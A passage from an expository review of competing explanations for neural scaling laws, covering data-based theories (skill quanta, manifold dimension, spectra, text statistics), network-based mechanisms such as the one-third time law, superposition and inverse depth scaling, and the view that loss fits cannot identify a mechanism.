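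This is weak support. The predicted value of a is 0.08 and the estimate is 0.24, with an uncertainty more than twice the predicted value. When Michaud and colleagues tested the method on an artificial task with a true slope of −1.4, they got about −1.1. The method also covers only tokens that the model already predicts well, whereas most of the average loss comes from tokens it predicts badly.

The theory also predicts a smaller exponent for data than for model size. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 for model size implies 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. The original Chinchilla constants imply 0.25 for data, and the fitted value is 0.28, which Michaud and colleagues took as slight support for the theory. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues removes this support, since its exponent of 0.348 for model size implies 0.26 for data, and the fitted value is 0.366.

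The assumption that frequency sets the order of learning is also too simple if some skills build on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) models the time to learn a quantum as proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, where difficulty depends on what the network can already compute. For example, a network that can square numbers needs only to repeat the operation to compute x⁸. Experiments with 64 simple parity tasks gave a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time, and the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the typical fall on one task. In a set of tasks with two levels, changing only how often each level appeared was enough to switch whether networks mostly learned the simple tasks or the composite ones first. Minniti and colleagues also recovered candidate quanta from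 the checkpoints of a small transformer that turns numerals into English number names, but did not do so for a general language model. If they are right, the order of learning depends on the state of the network as well as on the text.

The optimiser also affects the exponents. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. In the paper's alternative, the Domino model, the time to learn n skills is proportional to n with adaptive optimisers such as Adam. The exponents for steps and model size are then equal, even though the skill frequencies have not changed.

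Michaud and colleagues treat N and D as separate limits in their derivation. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adapts the derivation to runs that repeat their data, where extra passes supply no new rare skills. Model size and the amount of unique text then limit the same number n, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text there is. But the theory does not determine a single formula that combines the two limits.

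### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan derive a power law without assuming discrete skills. They suppose a network represents its inputs as points on a surface with d dimensions, the data manifold, where d is roughly the number of independent features that matter for the prediction. The network approximates a smooth function on this surface by dividing the surface into small cells.

If the cells have sides of length s, covering the surface takes about s^−d of them, so a network with N parameters can afford cells with s = N^(−1/d). With one constant prediction per cell, the error is proportional to s. Networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged, can fit a linear function in each cell, which reduces the error to about s². The loss depends on the square of the error, so

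L ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

up to a constant. This holds for cross-entropy too, because small errors in the predicted probabilities raise the loss in proportion to their square. The exponent for model size should therefore be about 4/d, or larger if the function has some simple structure that the network can exploit.

For Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076, d would be about 53. Halving the side of every cell would then take 2⁵³, or about nine quadrillion, times as many parameters. The largest model in that study had about two million times as many parameters as the smallest, but its cells would be only about a quarter narrower. The resolution would therefore change little over the whole range, which could explain why the power law holds over so many orders of magnitude.

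Sharma and Kaplan could measure the theory's main quantity, d, inside a language model, which is unusual for such a theory. They estimated d from the distances between each activation vector and its nearest neighbours. In small networks that learned to imitate random networks with 2 to 19 inputs, 4/d closely matched the measured exponent. In a GPT-type model, d was 90 or more, so 4/d was at most 0.044. The exponent of 0.076 is consistent with the lower bound but far from the predicted value. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that transformers may overlay several manifolds in the same layer, which would make the measured dimension too high. That may be right, but the theory still has no confirmed prediction for language.

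*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to the amount of data. If D training points cover a d-dimensional manifold, the distance from a new point to the nearest training point is about D^(−1/d), so the data exponent is again proportional to 1/d. The paper calls this the resolution-limited regime. It applies when either parameters or data are far more plentiful than the other requires, and the scarce one grows.

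They found a different exponent when the plentiful resource grows. A small network trained on more data approaches the best loss it can reach at its size. The remaining gap comes from chance differences between training samples, and their variance shrinks as 1/D. The exponent in this variance-limited regime is therefore 1 for any smooth loss, so it can't be used to infer the structure of the data. Experiments with several image data sets and architectures were consistent with this. Kaplan and colleagues used the same idea when they required their joint formula to expand in whole powers of 1/D.

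Bahri and colleagues also tested which changes to the data affect the resolution-limited exponent. Merging the 100 classes of an image data set into fewer, broader ones had no visible effect, but switching to another data set or adding random noise to the images changed the exponent considerably. The exponent therefore seems to depend more on the inputs than on the labels, though this distinction is hard to apply to language models, whose labels are the next tokens of the input. The exponent also rose with network width, up to a point, so the data did not completely determine it.

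### From a spectrum to a power law

Another group of theories starts from the spectrum of the data, which is the set of eigenvalues of its covariance matrix. This matrix records how the features of the inputs vary together, and each eigenvalue gives the amount of variation along one direction, or mode. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, computed these eigenvalues for a set of small images and for Wikipedia articles. Both spectra fell roughly as a power law from about the tenth eigenvalue, over a few orders of magnitude. They used GPT-2's embedding to turn the text's tokens into vectors, so the text spectrum may partly reflect that model.

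Maloney and colleagues then solved a model that fits a linear function to random features of such data. The power law in the data produced a power law in the loss, which levelled off once the size of the model or data set exceeded the number of modes in the data. Purely random data, without a power-law spectrum, produced no scaling law. Their solution describes the best possible fit, so it does not include training time.

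Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, added gradient descent. In the simplest case, with unlimited data and model size, the gradient for each mode is proportional to the remaining error in that mode multiplied by its eigenvalue λ(k). Every small step therefore removes a fixed fraction of the error, and the error decays exponentially. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, each weighted by the mode's importance m(k):

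L(t) = Σ m(k) · e^(−2λ(k)t)

Now let both quantities follow power laws, with λ(k) = k^−u and m(k) = k^−v, where v is greater than 1. The kth mode takes a time of about k^u to learn. At time t, the model has therefore mostly learned the modes up to k* = t^(1/u) and has barely started on the later ones. Adding up the importance of the later modes gives approximately

L(t) ∝ k*^−(v−1) = t^(−(v−1)/u)

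One of Bordelon and colleagues' simulations used u = 1.25 and v = 1.5, which gives a characteristic learning time of 18 for the tenth mode, 316 for the hundredth and 5,600 for the thousandth. Each mode's error decays exponentially, but because these times are spread out, the total loss falls only as t^−0.4, so training ten times as long multiplies it by 0.40.

A model can represent only about as many modes as it has parameters, so for most tasks the exponent for model size is v − 1, or 0.5 in this example. Training time and model size have different exponents because the time exponent also depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall. When u is greater than 1, the best use of extra compute is to increase training time faster than model size. If training never repeats data, only training time and model size limit the loss, apart from noise due to small batches.

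When u and v both equal 1 + a, the time exponent is a/(1+a), the same as in the quantization model. Quanta are learned abruptly and modes gradually, so we cannot tell from the exponent which is happening.

Bordelon and colleagues tested their theory on networks that sort images of living things from images of other objects. They predicted from the spectrum of the untrained networks that the loss would fall with compute C as C^−0.05. Linearised networks, whose features stay fixed during training, matched this prediction well. In networks that were free to learn new features, the loss fell faster, with a substantially different exponent. The linear theory therefore failed for networks that violated its main assumption, that features stay fixed. This assumption is also doubtful for language models, which develop representations of syntax and meaning during training.

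### Predicting exponents from text

The theories so far depend on quantities that are hard to measure in text, such as the frequencies of skills or the spectrum of features a network has yet to learn. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts the data exponent from two statistics of the training text. This result is the strongest evidence for the view that the power law comes from the data.

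The first statistic describes how much a longer context helps. H(n) is the entropy of the next token when one knows the previous n tokens. It falls as n grows and approaches a limit, H(∞), approximately as

H(n) − H(∞) ∝ n^−γ

The second describes how the dependence between tokens changes with distance. For every pair of vocabulary entries, Cagnetta and colleagues compared how often the two occur n positions apart with how often they would by chance. They put the differences in a matrix and measured the strength of the correlation by the matrix's largest singular value, which falls roughly as n^−β.

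A sample of D tokens estimates these differences with a random error of about D^(−1/2). A correlation stands out from the noise only if it is larger than this, so the greatest distance at which a network can use earlier tokens satisfies n^−β = D^(−1/2). This distance, which they call the prediction horizon, is therefore proportional to D^(1/(2β)). If the network makes good use of everything within the horizon, its reducible loss is about the entropy it could still remove with a longer context:

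L − H(∞) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

The team trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used GPT-2-style models on both, and LLaMA-style models on TinyStories as well. The measured statistics gave these predictions:

| Data set | γ | β | Predicted data exponent |
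|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

The formula has no constants that the team could adjust to match the loss curves. The team then fitted exponents directly to the curves. On WikiText, the 95% confidence interval overlapped the predicted range even when the fit included all 8 points. On TinyStories, it overlapped when the fit used up to 10 of the first 12 points. For TinyStories, the theory implies that ten times as much data lengthens the horizon by a factor of 3.7 and cuts the reducible loss to 65% of its previous value.

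They also measured the loss separately for predictions with different amounts of context. The curves looked very different, but nearly coincided once the team rescaled them using γ and β. This is a stricter test than matching one slope, since all the curves have to line up. The LLaMA-style model was a partial exception, with curves that lined up best for β between 0.6 and 0.7.

The derivation assumes that a network quickly learns to use the context within its horizon. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the avoidable part of the loss fell faster with data than the rate predicted for the overall loss, as the theory requires. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for methods with fixed features. The exponent is therefore a property of the text only for networks that satisfy the assumption.

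If the theory is correct, more data lets a network use longer contexts. Earlier work cited in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) agrees with this, finding that language models learn to use short sequences of tokens before longer ones. However, each point on Cagnetta and colleagues' curves is a separate model trained on a different amount of text, so the curves show what becomes learnable with more data but not the order of learning within one run. The check on the main assumption also used losses, not weights or activations.

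Almost every long context is unique, so the team could not measure the entropy for long contexts by counting and instead estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Several architectures gave consistent values, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. On WikiText, the decay of the correlations changes slope at a distance of around 32 tokens, and β describes only the part before that. The formula applies to the reducible loss, but the team fitted γ to the unadjusted losses and compared the formula's prediction with the slope of the total loss. The reducible and total losses agree only if H(∞) is small compared with the losses in the experiments.

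A power law may not describe the entropy equally well in larger models. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) measured how the loss of OLMo 2, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and DCLM falls with context length on web text. Its theoretical curves fitted most of the data very well. But for Llama and Qwen, the loss fell faster than a power law at short context lengths, the part of the curve from which Cagnetta and colleagues estimate γ.

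Word frequencies alone do not explain the scaling laws. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law: the ith most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to i^−z, with z close to 1. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a model that predicts each word from only the previous one, using fixed random vectors of limited width to represent words. If z is greater than 1, the extra error due to the limited width falls as a power law with exponent z − 1. If z is exactly 1, the error falls only logarithmically. With a vocabulary of 50,000, increasing the width from 1 to 224 would only halve the extra error. If z is less than 1, the error hardly falls until the width is a sizeable fraction of the vocabulary size.

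Enoch and Dohmatob measured z = 0.94 in both WikiText-2 and OpenWebText, and their model's errors on real text closely matched the theory. Real word frequencies are therefore just outside the range in which this model produces a pure power law. The result concerns squared error and fixed word vectors, so it need not hold for transformers, which learn their vectors and use longer contexts. But it shows that a power law in the data does not automatically produce a power law in the loss.

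### Are the models too simple?

Most of these theories concern linear models or artificial tasks. A linear model cannot learn new features, and the parity tasks consist of separate skills because their designers made them that way. Studying such cases can prove that power-law data can produce a scaling law, but not that it does so in a language model.

Defenders can answer that their argument assumes very little about the network. Whether the pieces are skills, modes or longer contexts, the loss follows a power law if the network learns them in roughly the right order and their importance has a power-law tail. Maloney and colleagues similarly think that learning new features is probably not essential to scaling laws, because their random features reproduce both the power law and the plateau.

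This view explains the shape of the curve better than the exponent. Feature learning changed the exponents in the image networks that Bordelon and colleagues trained, so a theory that ignores feature learning can't be relied on for numerical predictions. The view also weakens any conclusion about the inside of the network, because a successful prediction can reveal less about how a network learns when the argument behind it depends less on that process.

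Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments address the objection more directly, because they use standard transformers and, at least with WikiText, ordinary text. Their main weakness is scale, since the longest horizon was a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest current models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 or more. The theory also covers only runs in which data is the limiting resource, so it does not predict the exponents for model size or compute. Other researchers have produced scaling laws from data without a power law, so a power law in the data can't be the only source.

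## The view that the power law comes from the network and its training

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences that contain no power law. They generated the sequences from random walks on a random graph of 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 links, in which every pair of nodes had the same chance of a link. Each step went to any neighbour with equal probability, and the transformers had to predict the next node. In such walks all nodes appear about equally often, and the correlation between steps fades exponentially with distance. The reducible loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. The best exponential curves had squared errors about 7 times those of the power-law fits for model size and 24 times for data.

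Ordinary statistics explains part of the power law. Estimating the walk's probabilities by counting transitions would give an excess loss proportional to 1/D, as in Bahri and colleagues' variance-limited regime. The transformers improved more slowly than this, so the network or its training seems to have affected the exponent.

Yizhou Liu, Jeff Gore and colleagues have developed this idea furthest. They argue that generic features of transformers and gradient descent fix the exponents, while the data mostly set the coefficients. They propose separate mechanisms for training time, width and depth. If they are right, networks trained on very different texts would have the same exponents, and nobody could use those exponents to infer which patterns a network learned first.

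### Training time and the exponent of one third

A transformer turns its final scores y for the vocabulary entries, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(i) = e^y(i) / Σ e^y(j)

To give one token a probability near 1, the network must make that token's logit much larger than the others. With only one other token, a gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a gap of 5 gives 0.993, but no finite gap gives 1. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how fast gradient descent widens these gaps when the correct distribution is peaked, meaning that most of the probability is on a few tokens.

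A single layer with a softmax, the "student", learned to match the output of a fixed layer of the same kind, the "teacher". The student's weights soon pointed in nearly the same directions as the teacher's, and after that they mostly grew in magnitude. One number, the standard deviation β of the student's logits, therefore describes most of the later training.

The easiest way to see how the loss depends on β is an argument from a follow-up paper, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026). Suppose that the teacher is nearly certain of the right token and that only one rival matters. The gap between their logits in the student is βg, where g varies from input to input but stays fixed as β grows. The student's loss on an input is then

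ln(1 + e^(−βg))

which is negligible unless g is smaller than about 1/β. In varied data, some inputs are near-ties, with g arbitrarily close to zero, so the share of inputs that still contribute is proportional to 1/β. The average loss is therefore c/β for some constant c.

Gradient descent increases β at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss:

dβ/dτ ∝ −dL/dβ = c/β²

Here τ is the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far, which is proportional to the number of steps if the learning rate is constant. The slope shrinks faster than the loss because a larger β helps each remaining near-tie only in proportion to its small gap g. Multiplying both sides by β² and integrating gives β³ ∝ τ, so

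β ∝ τ^(1/3) and L ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Training must run eight times as long to halve this part of the loss. The data affect the constant c, through the number of near-ties, but not the exponent. In simulations, Liu and colleagues also found an exponent of about one third when they gave the inputs a power-law structure, when they added layers, and when a small network learned to classify handwritten digits.

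The power law holds only while the student's β is large enough for its predictions to be peaked but far below the teacher's β. When the teacher's distribution was flat, the loss fell almost exponentially. For random Gaussian logits and a vocabulary of typical size, the lower limit on β is about 4.55. Liu and colleagues took Chinchilla's irreducible loss of 1.69 nats as an upper bound on the entropy of text, which corresponds to a target β of at least 6.87. If the target is close to that minimum, the law holds over only a narrow range of β.

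The derivation also doesn't cover weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and is commonly used to train real models. With weight decay, β almost stopped growing, yet the loss kept falling as τ^(−1/3). Liu and colleagues attribute this to the weights continuing to rotate towards the teacher's, but they have only a heuristic explanation for the exponent.

### Width and overlapping features

Most transformers have a width m of at most a few thousand, while the vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries and text involves many more concepts. A network can still represent them all through superposition, in which features share dimensions and their vectors overlap. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that these overlaps make the loss fall as 1/m.

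In a space with m dimensions, the squares of a length-1 vector's components along any m perpendicular directions add up to 1, so their average is 1/m. Two random vectors of length 1 therefore have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, and their typical overlap is 1/√m. If there are far more vectors than dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by about 1/√m or more, however carefully the vectors are arranged.

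When one feature is active, reading out another picks up a false signal equal to the overlap between their vectors. The squared error is the square of this overlap, which is typically about 1/√m in a network of width m, so the loss is proportional to 1/m. Cross-entropy behaves the same way when the overlaps are small. The typical overlap is about 0.03 at a width of 1,000. Increasing the width to 4,000 halves the overlap and cuts this part of the loss to a quarter.

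Liu and colleagues tested the argument on a small network that compresses a list of up to 10,240 features into m numbers and then reconstructs it. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing the weight decay. With little superposition, the network stored the most frequent features and ignored the rest. The loss was then roughly the total frequency of the ignored features, as in the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues. It followed a power law only if the frequencies did. With strong superposition, the exponent was close to 1 whether the frequencies fell exponentially, linearly or as a power law.

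If feature frequencies are very uneven, the data again determine the exponent. When the ith most common feature had a frequency proportional to i^−z, the measured exponent for width was approximately the larger of 1 and 2(z − 1), so it rises above 1 once z exceeds 1.5. Token frequencies have z close to 1, below that threshold. Liu and colleagues found this rule by experiment and can explain it at the two extremes of z, but not where the change occurs. According to their results, either view of scaling can be correct for the same data, depending on how much superposition the network uses.

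### Depth and averaging

At a fixed number of parameters, depth has only a weak effect on loss. Kaplan and colleagues remarked that this would follow if deeper transformers behave like ensembles of shallower ones. Other researchers had suggested the same of residual networks, in which each layer adds an update to the vector it receives. Kaplan and colleagues did not test the idea, but Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) turned it into a quantitative law in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*.

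Suppose that each of ℓ layers makes its own attempt at the same correction and that the network averages the attempts. Let A be the mean squared error of one attempt and C the mean product of the errors of two different attempts. Squaring the average error gives ℓ terms of the first kind and ℓ(ℓ − 1) of the second, all divided by ℓ², so

mean squared error = C + (A − C)/ℓ

Errors that the layers share remain however deep the network is, but independent errors partly cancel, so their mean squared contribution falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the part of the loss caused by independent errors also falls as 1/ℓ.

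Depth could also help by letting successive layers build more and more abstract features, in which case its effect would depend on the data. Or the layers could approximate a smooth path by many small steps. Liu and colleagues show that each of the ℓ steps would then have an error proportional to 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, the sum of their squares is proportional to 1/ℓ³, and so is the loss.

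They tested these predictions by training students of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a teacher of 128 layers. When the teacher's layers had unrelated random weights, the exponent was close to 1. When all the teacher's layers were identical, which makes the path smooth, the exponent was near 1 early in training and rose to about 3 by the end. It stayed near 1 much longer if the target distributions were peaked. An exponent of 1 can therefore mean either that the layers are averaging or that a network with a smooth path has not finished training.

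Liu and colleagues did not explain why layers would make similar attempts. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), who also derived the formula with A and C, offer one possible reason in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*. They gave small networks a list of labelled examples and the task of finding the average label of the two most similar to a new example. Attention, the part of a transformer that draws on earlier tokens, normally uses a softmax to set how much weight each token gets. With this softmax, every layer could focus on the relevant examples, and the loss fell as 1/ℓ for every data spectrum they tried. Without it, the loss levelled off after one or two layers.

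Extra layers also improved the predictions for strong and weak directions in the data at similar rates, unlike in theories based on the data's spectrum, where strong directions improve first. However, the network was designed so that its output was exactly an average over layers, which guaranteed part of the result. Versions closer to a standard transformer showed similar but less clear signs of the law. On an easier task that required copying only one label, a single layer with softmax was enough, and there was no scaling with depth.

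### The combined formula

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, add the three effects to an irreducible loss E:

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + E

They assume that any interaction between the terms is small in large, well-trained models. If every step uses new text, and the batch size, peak learning rate and shape of the schedule stay the same, τ is proportional to the number of training tokens D, and the first term becomes c_D/D^(1/3).

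The law for model size follows from choosing the best shape. A transformer has N ≈ 12m²ℓ parameters, so making it 1% wider at a fixed N requires making it about 2% shallower. The width term then falls by 1% and the depth term rises by 2%. At the best shape the two changes cancel:

c_m/m = 2c_ℓ/ℓ, or m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ)

Width and depth should therefore grow in proportion, so both grow as N^(1/3). Since each term is inversely proportional to one of them, the terms add up to c_N/N^(1/3) for some constant c_N.

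What remains is to split the compute budget C = 6ND between N and D. The two terms have the same exponent, so their sum is smallest when they are equal:

c_N/N^(1/3) = c_D/D^(1/3), or D/N = (c_D/c_N)³

The best number of tokens per parameter is therefore constant, as in the Chinchilla study. N and D both grow as C^(1/2), and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6). Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.68, and halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute. At the optimum, half of the reducible loss comes from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth.

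With the constants that Liu and Gore fitted to the Chinchilla runs, a model of the best shape with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of

1.785 + 327/N^(1/3) + 1,084/D^(1/3) = 1.785 + 0.079 + 0.097 = 1.96

This is within 0.02 nats of the value from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, which had free exponents.

### How well the formula fits

Liu and Gore tested the formula on Pythia, on the Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, and on Farseer, a separately designed collection of models. Their main fits held the exponents at the theoretical values. They also let the exponents vary as a check:

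| Models | Left out of the fit | Exponents when free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | First one or two checkpoints of each model; the two smallest models in the fit of width and depth | Time 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | The 10 runs with the least data, out of 245 | Data 0.34 ± 0.01, width 0.87 ± 0.06, depth 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | The 80 runs with the highest loss, out of 404 | Data 0.349 ± 0.009, model size 0.30 ± 0.01 |

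The time law has the most direct support. Liu and Gore measured the loss of eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at 13 checkpoints each. They fitted a separate final loss for each model. After they subtracted it, the eight training curves nearly coincided. The free exponents in the table come from four of the eight models. Kaplan and colleagues had found a much larger exponent of 0.76 for training curves, but they plotted loss against steps instead of summed learning rate, and they took each curve's final loss from their law for model size. The choice of final loss changes the exponent, as the choice of irreducible loss does.

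The Pythia models are less informative about width and depth because the fit estimates three constants from only six final losses. The Chinchilla runs cover more combinations of width and depth. In the Farseer models, width and depth always increase together, so their losses can be used to test only the combined law for model size.

Leaving out some runs is reasonable, because the theory applies only to well-trained models. But Liu and Gore chose how many Chinchilla and Farseer runs to leave out by minimising the uncertainty of the fitted constants, which tends to keep the runs that fit the formula. Even so, Farseer's exponent for model size is about three standard errors below one third, and Chinchilla's exponent for width is about two standard errors below 1. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla runs separately for each model size, the data exponents ranged from about 0.3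 to 0.6, with an average of 0.41.

Kaplan and colleagues' experiments on model shape provide another check on the combined formula. With Liu and Gore's Chinchilla constants, the formula gives a transformer with 6 layers of width 4,288 a loss about 0.29 nats higher than one with 48 layers of width 1,600. Kaplan and colleagues found a difference of at most 3%, or about 0.07 nats. The constants come from different runs, and six layers may be too few for the formula to apply. The formula agrees with their finding for less extreme shapes, since it gives an increase in reducible loss of less than 5% for any ratio of width to depth between about 20 and 180.

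The coefficients are also hard to estimate precisely. The best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the cube of c_D/c_N, so small errors in the coefficients change it substantially. On the 235 Chinchilla runs, fitting width and depth separately gives a best ratio of 36 tokens per parameter, while treating model size as one variable gives coefficients that imply 24. This is a problem for a theory in which the coefficients determine how to design a model.

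### Measurements inside the networks

The time law predicts how the inside of the network changes as well as the loss, because β should grow as τ^(1/3). In Pythia, Liu and colleagues found that the output layer's logits grew at about this rate at first, then stopped growing while the loss kept following the one-third law. Because Pythia was trained with considerable weight decay, they suggested that the output layer's weights had continued to improve by rotating.

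In September 2026, three of the researchers, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, revised this explanation. They pointed out that a transformer contains many softmax functions, because each layer has several attention heads, and each head uses a softmax to determine which earlier tokens to draw on. They built a small model with one softmax in the middle and another at the end. The loss followed the one-third law whenever at least one softmax had to learn a peaked distribution, and could fall much faster when neither did. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the loss is proportional to 1/β for any reasonable measure of error, so a softmax in a middle layer can have the same effect as one at the output.

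In Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model, many attention heads in the later layers had very peaked distributions. Late in training, the logits of some of these heads were still growing with an exponent near one third, but the output layer's logits were not. The OLMo models showed the same pattern. Near-ties between the two highest logits also occurred, as the derivation requires.

They then trained a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to match the logits of an already trained copy, using squared error, which bypasses the output softmax. The output logits levelled off, but some attention logits kept growing at about the predicted rate, and the later part of the loss curve still had an exponent of about one third. The loss should have fallen much faster if the output softmax had been the only cause of slow training. This experiment provides the best evidence for any of the three mechanisms,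 because it removed one suspected cause. It does not prove that attention causes the power law in ordinary pretraining. Proving that would require changing how sharply attention must focus and seeing whether the exponent changes.

The internal evidence for the width law is weaker. In the superposition study, Liu and colleagues examined the output layers of four model families, with models ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. These layers have one vector for each vocabulary entry, and the mean squared overlap between the vectors was roughly proportional to 1/m. This confirms that the vectors overlap, but random vectors would give the same result, so it is not evidence that the overlaps cause the loss. The loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, but wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so this figure does not isolate the effect of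 width.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues studied depth by measuring how far each layer of Pythia turns the vector it receives. In the 410-million-parameter model, the first and last layers each turned it by almost a right angle, and most of the layers between them turned it by similar, smaller angles. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens, and the exceptions they checked were the first tokens of documents, which changed little in the middle layers. In deeper models, each middle layer turned the vector by a smaller angle, roughly inversely proportional to depth, as expected if the same computation is divided among more layers. The directions of successive updates were only weakly correlated, which is evidence against the vector following a smooth path through the layers.

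These measurements resemble those from the toy networks that average, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same pattern. They also found signs that layers specialise. They gave a Pythia model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and corrupted the vectors for the landmark's name, so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored one internal vector at a time and found two groups of layers where doing so could repair the prediction. The earlier group seemed to retrieve information about the Space Needle, and the later one to extract the city. Averaging may happen only within such groups, in which case the loss could fall as 1/ℓ even in a network whose layers do quite different jobs.

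### Whether the exponents stay fixed when the data change

Barkeshli and colleagues' results on random walks show that scaling laws don't require a power law in the data, which supports the general idea that they can have another source. The results give less support to the claim that the exponents are fixed. The data exponent was 0.75, far from one third, and on a smaller graph with 1,000 nodes the exponents were about 0.67 for model size and 0.68 for data.

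The second part of their study used simplified versions of language. The simplest text came from a bigram model, which chooses each token from the previous one alone, with probabilities taken from web pages. More complex text came from small transformers trained on the same web pages. Barkeshli and colleagues then trained new two-layer transformers on each kind of text and on the real pages. The ranges are standard deviations across separate fits:

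| Training text | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.55 ± 0.05 |
| One-layer transformer | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.06 |
| Two-layer transformer | 0.50 ± 0.09 | 0.46 ± 0.05 |
| Real web pages | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

As the text becomes simpler, the exponent for model size rises from about 0.5 to 0.98, though nearly all of the increase comes in the last step, when the text is generated by the bigram model instead of the one-layer transformer. The learning networks had the same architecture throughout, so the change must come from the data, which is evidence against the view that exponents depend only on the network. The data exponent hardly changes, as Liu and Gore would expect, but it stays near one half instead of one third.

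The way the network is trained may also affect the exponent. For these runs, Barkeshli and colleagues used maximal update parameterisation, a set of rules for adjusting initial weights and learning rates as a network gets wider. With the standard rules, the exponent for model size on real text was about 0.35. Barkeshli and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the two sets of runs also differed in batch size and context length. If the parameterisation does change the exponent, then the exponent depends on a training choice that, according to Liu and Gore, should affect only the coefficients.

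The runs with standard rules also allow a rough test of the width law. The networks in these runs had two layers and widths of 64 to 2,048, and with a vocabulary of about 50,000, the embedding table held more parameters than the layers at every width. The parameter count N therefore grows faster than the width m but slower than m^1.5. If the loss fell as 1/m, the exponent for N would be between 0.67 and 1, about two to three times the measured 0.35. Liu and Gore could reply that their formula describes large models with many layers, where the effects of width and depth are easier to separate. They could say the same about the random walks. But this reply would also make the theory hard to refute with small, controlled experiments, in which researchers can vary the data freely.

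Exponents measured on ordinary text also disagree with the theory. Cagnetta and colleagues found data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, well below the predicted one third. Liu and Gore attribute the gap to an earlier stage of training.

### Steps or unique data

The two views differ on whether repeating old text helps once new text runs out. Liu and Gore argue that the loss falls with the amount of data only because more data normally means more training steps. Once a data set is large and varied enough to give accurate gradients, further steps on the same text should keep lowering the loss, so they describe pretraining as limited by steps rather than by unique data. If the loss instead comes from rare patterns that the network has not yet seen often enough, repeating old text cannot supply the missing ones.

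The fits cannot separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more unique data, because every step of the Chinchilla runs used new text. Repetition clearly has limits, since the loss on held-out text eventually stopped improving when Kaplan and colleagues trained a large network repeatedly on small subsets of their data. Liu and Gore's claim is about data sets above some minimum size, which they do not specify. One could test it by comparing runs with the same model, number of steps and learning-rate schedule but different amounts of unique text. If they are right, the losses should be nearly the same until the unique text becomes too scarce to give accurate gradients.

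On Liu and Gore's account, a better data mixture or optimiser would lower the coefficients and save a constant factor of compute, but the exponents would stay the same. They cite Muon, a newer optimiser that seems to speed up training by a constant factor compared with Adam. To change the time exponent, developers would have to remove the bottleneck, for example by designing attention so that it does not need to learn such sharp distributions.

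## The view that fits to loss cannot identify a mechanism

Published losses give some support to both exponents derived from text and exponents derived from the network. According to a third view, this is to be expected because a scaling law summarises the outcome of training, and many different processes could have the same outcome. Even an excellent fit therefore cannot show which process took place. One can hold this view and still trust the laws and the forecasts based on them.

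### The comparison with the ideal gas law

Kaplan and colleagues suggested this reading themselves. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas and depends on hardly any details of its molecules. They still wanted to derive the formulas from a theory, "a 'statistical mechanics' underlying the 'thermodynamics' we have observed". They did not know which of their results depended on the structure of language and which would hold for any data. They also drew a comparison with the economy, whose smooth overall growth does not show which technologies produced it.

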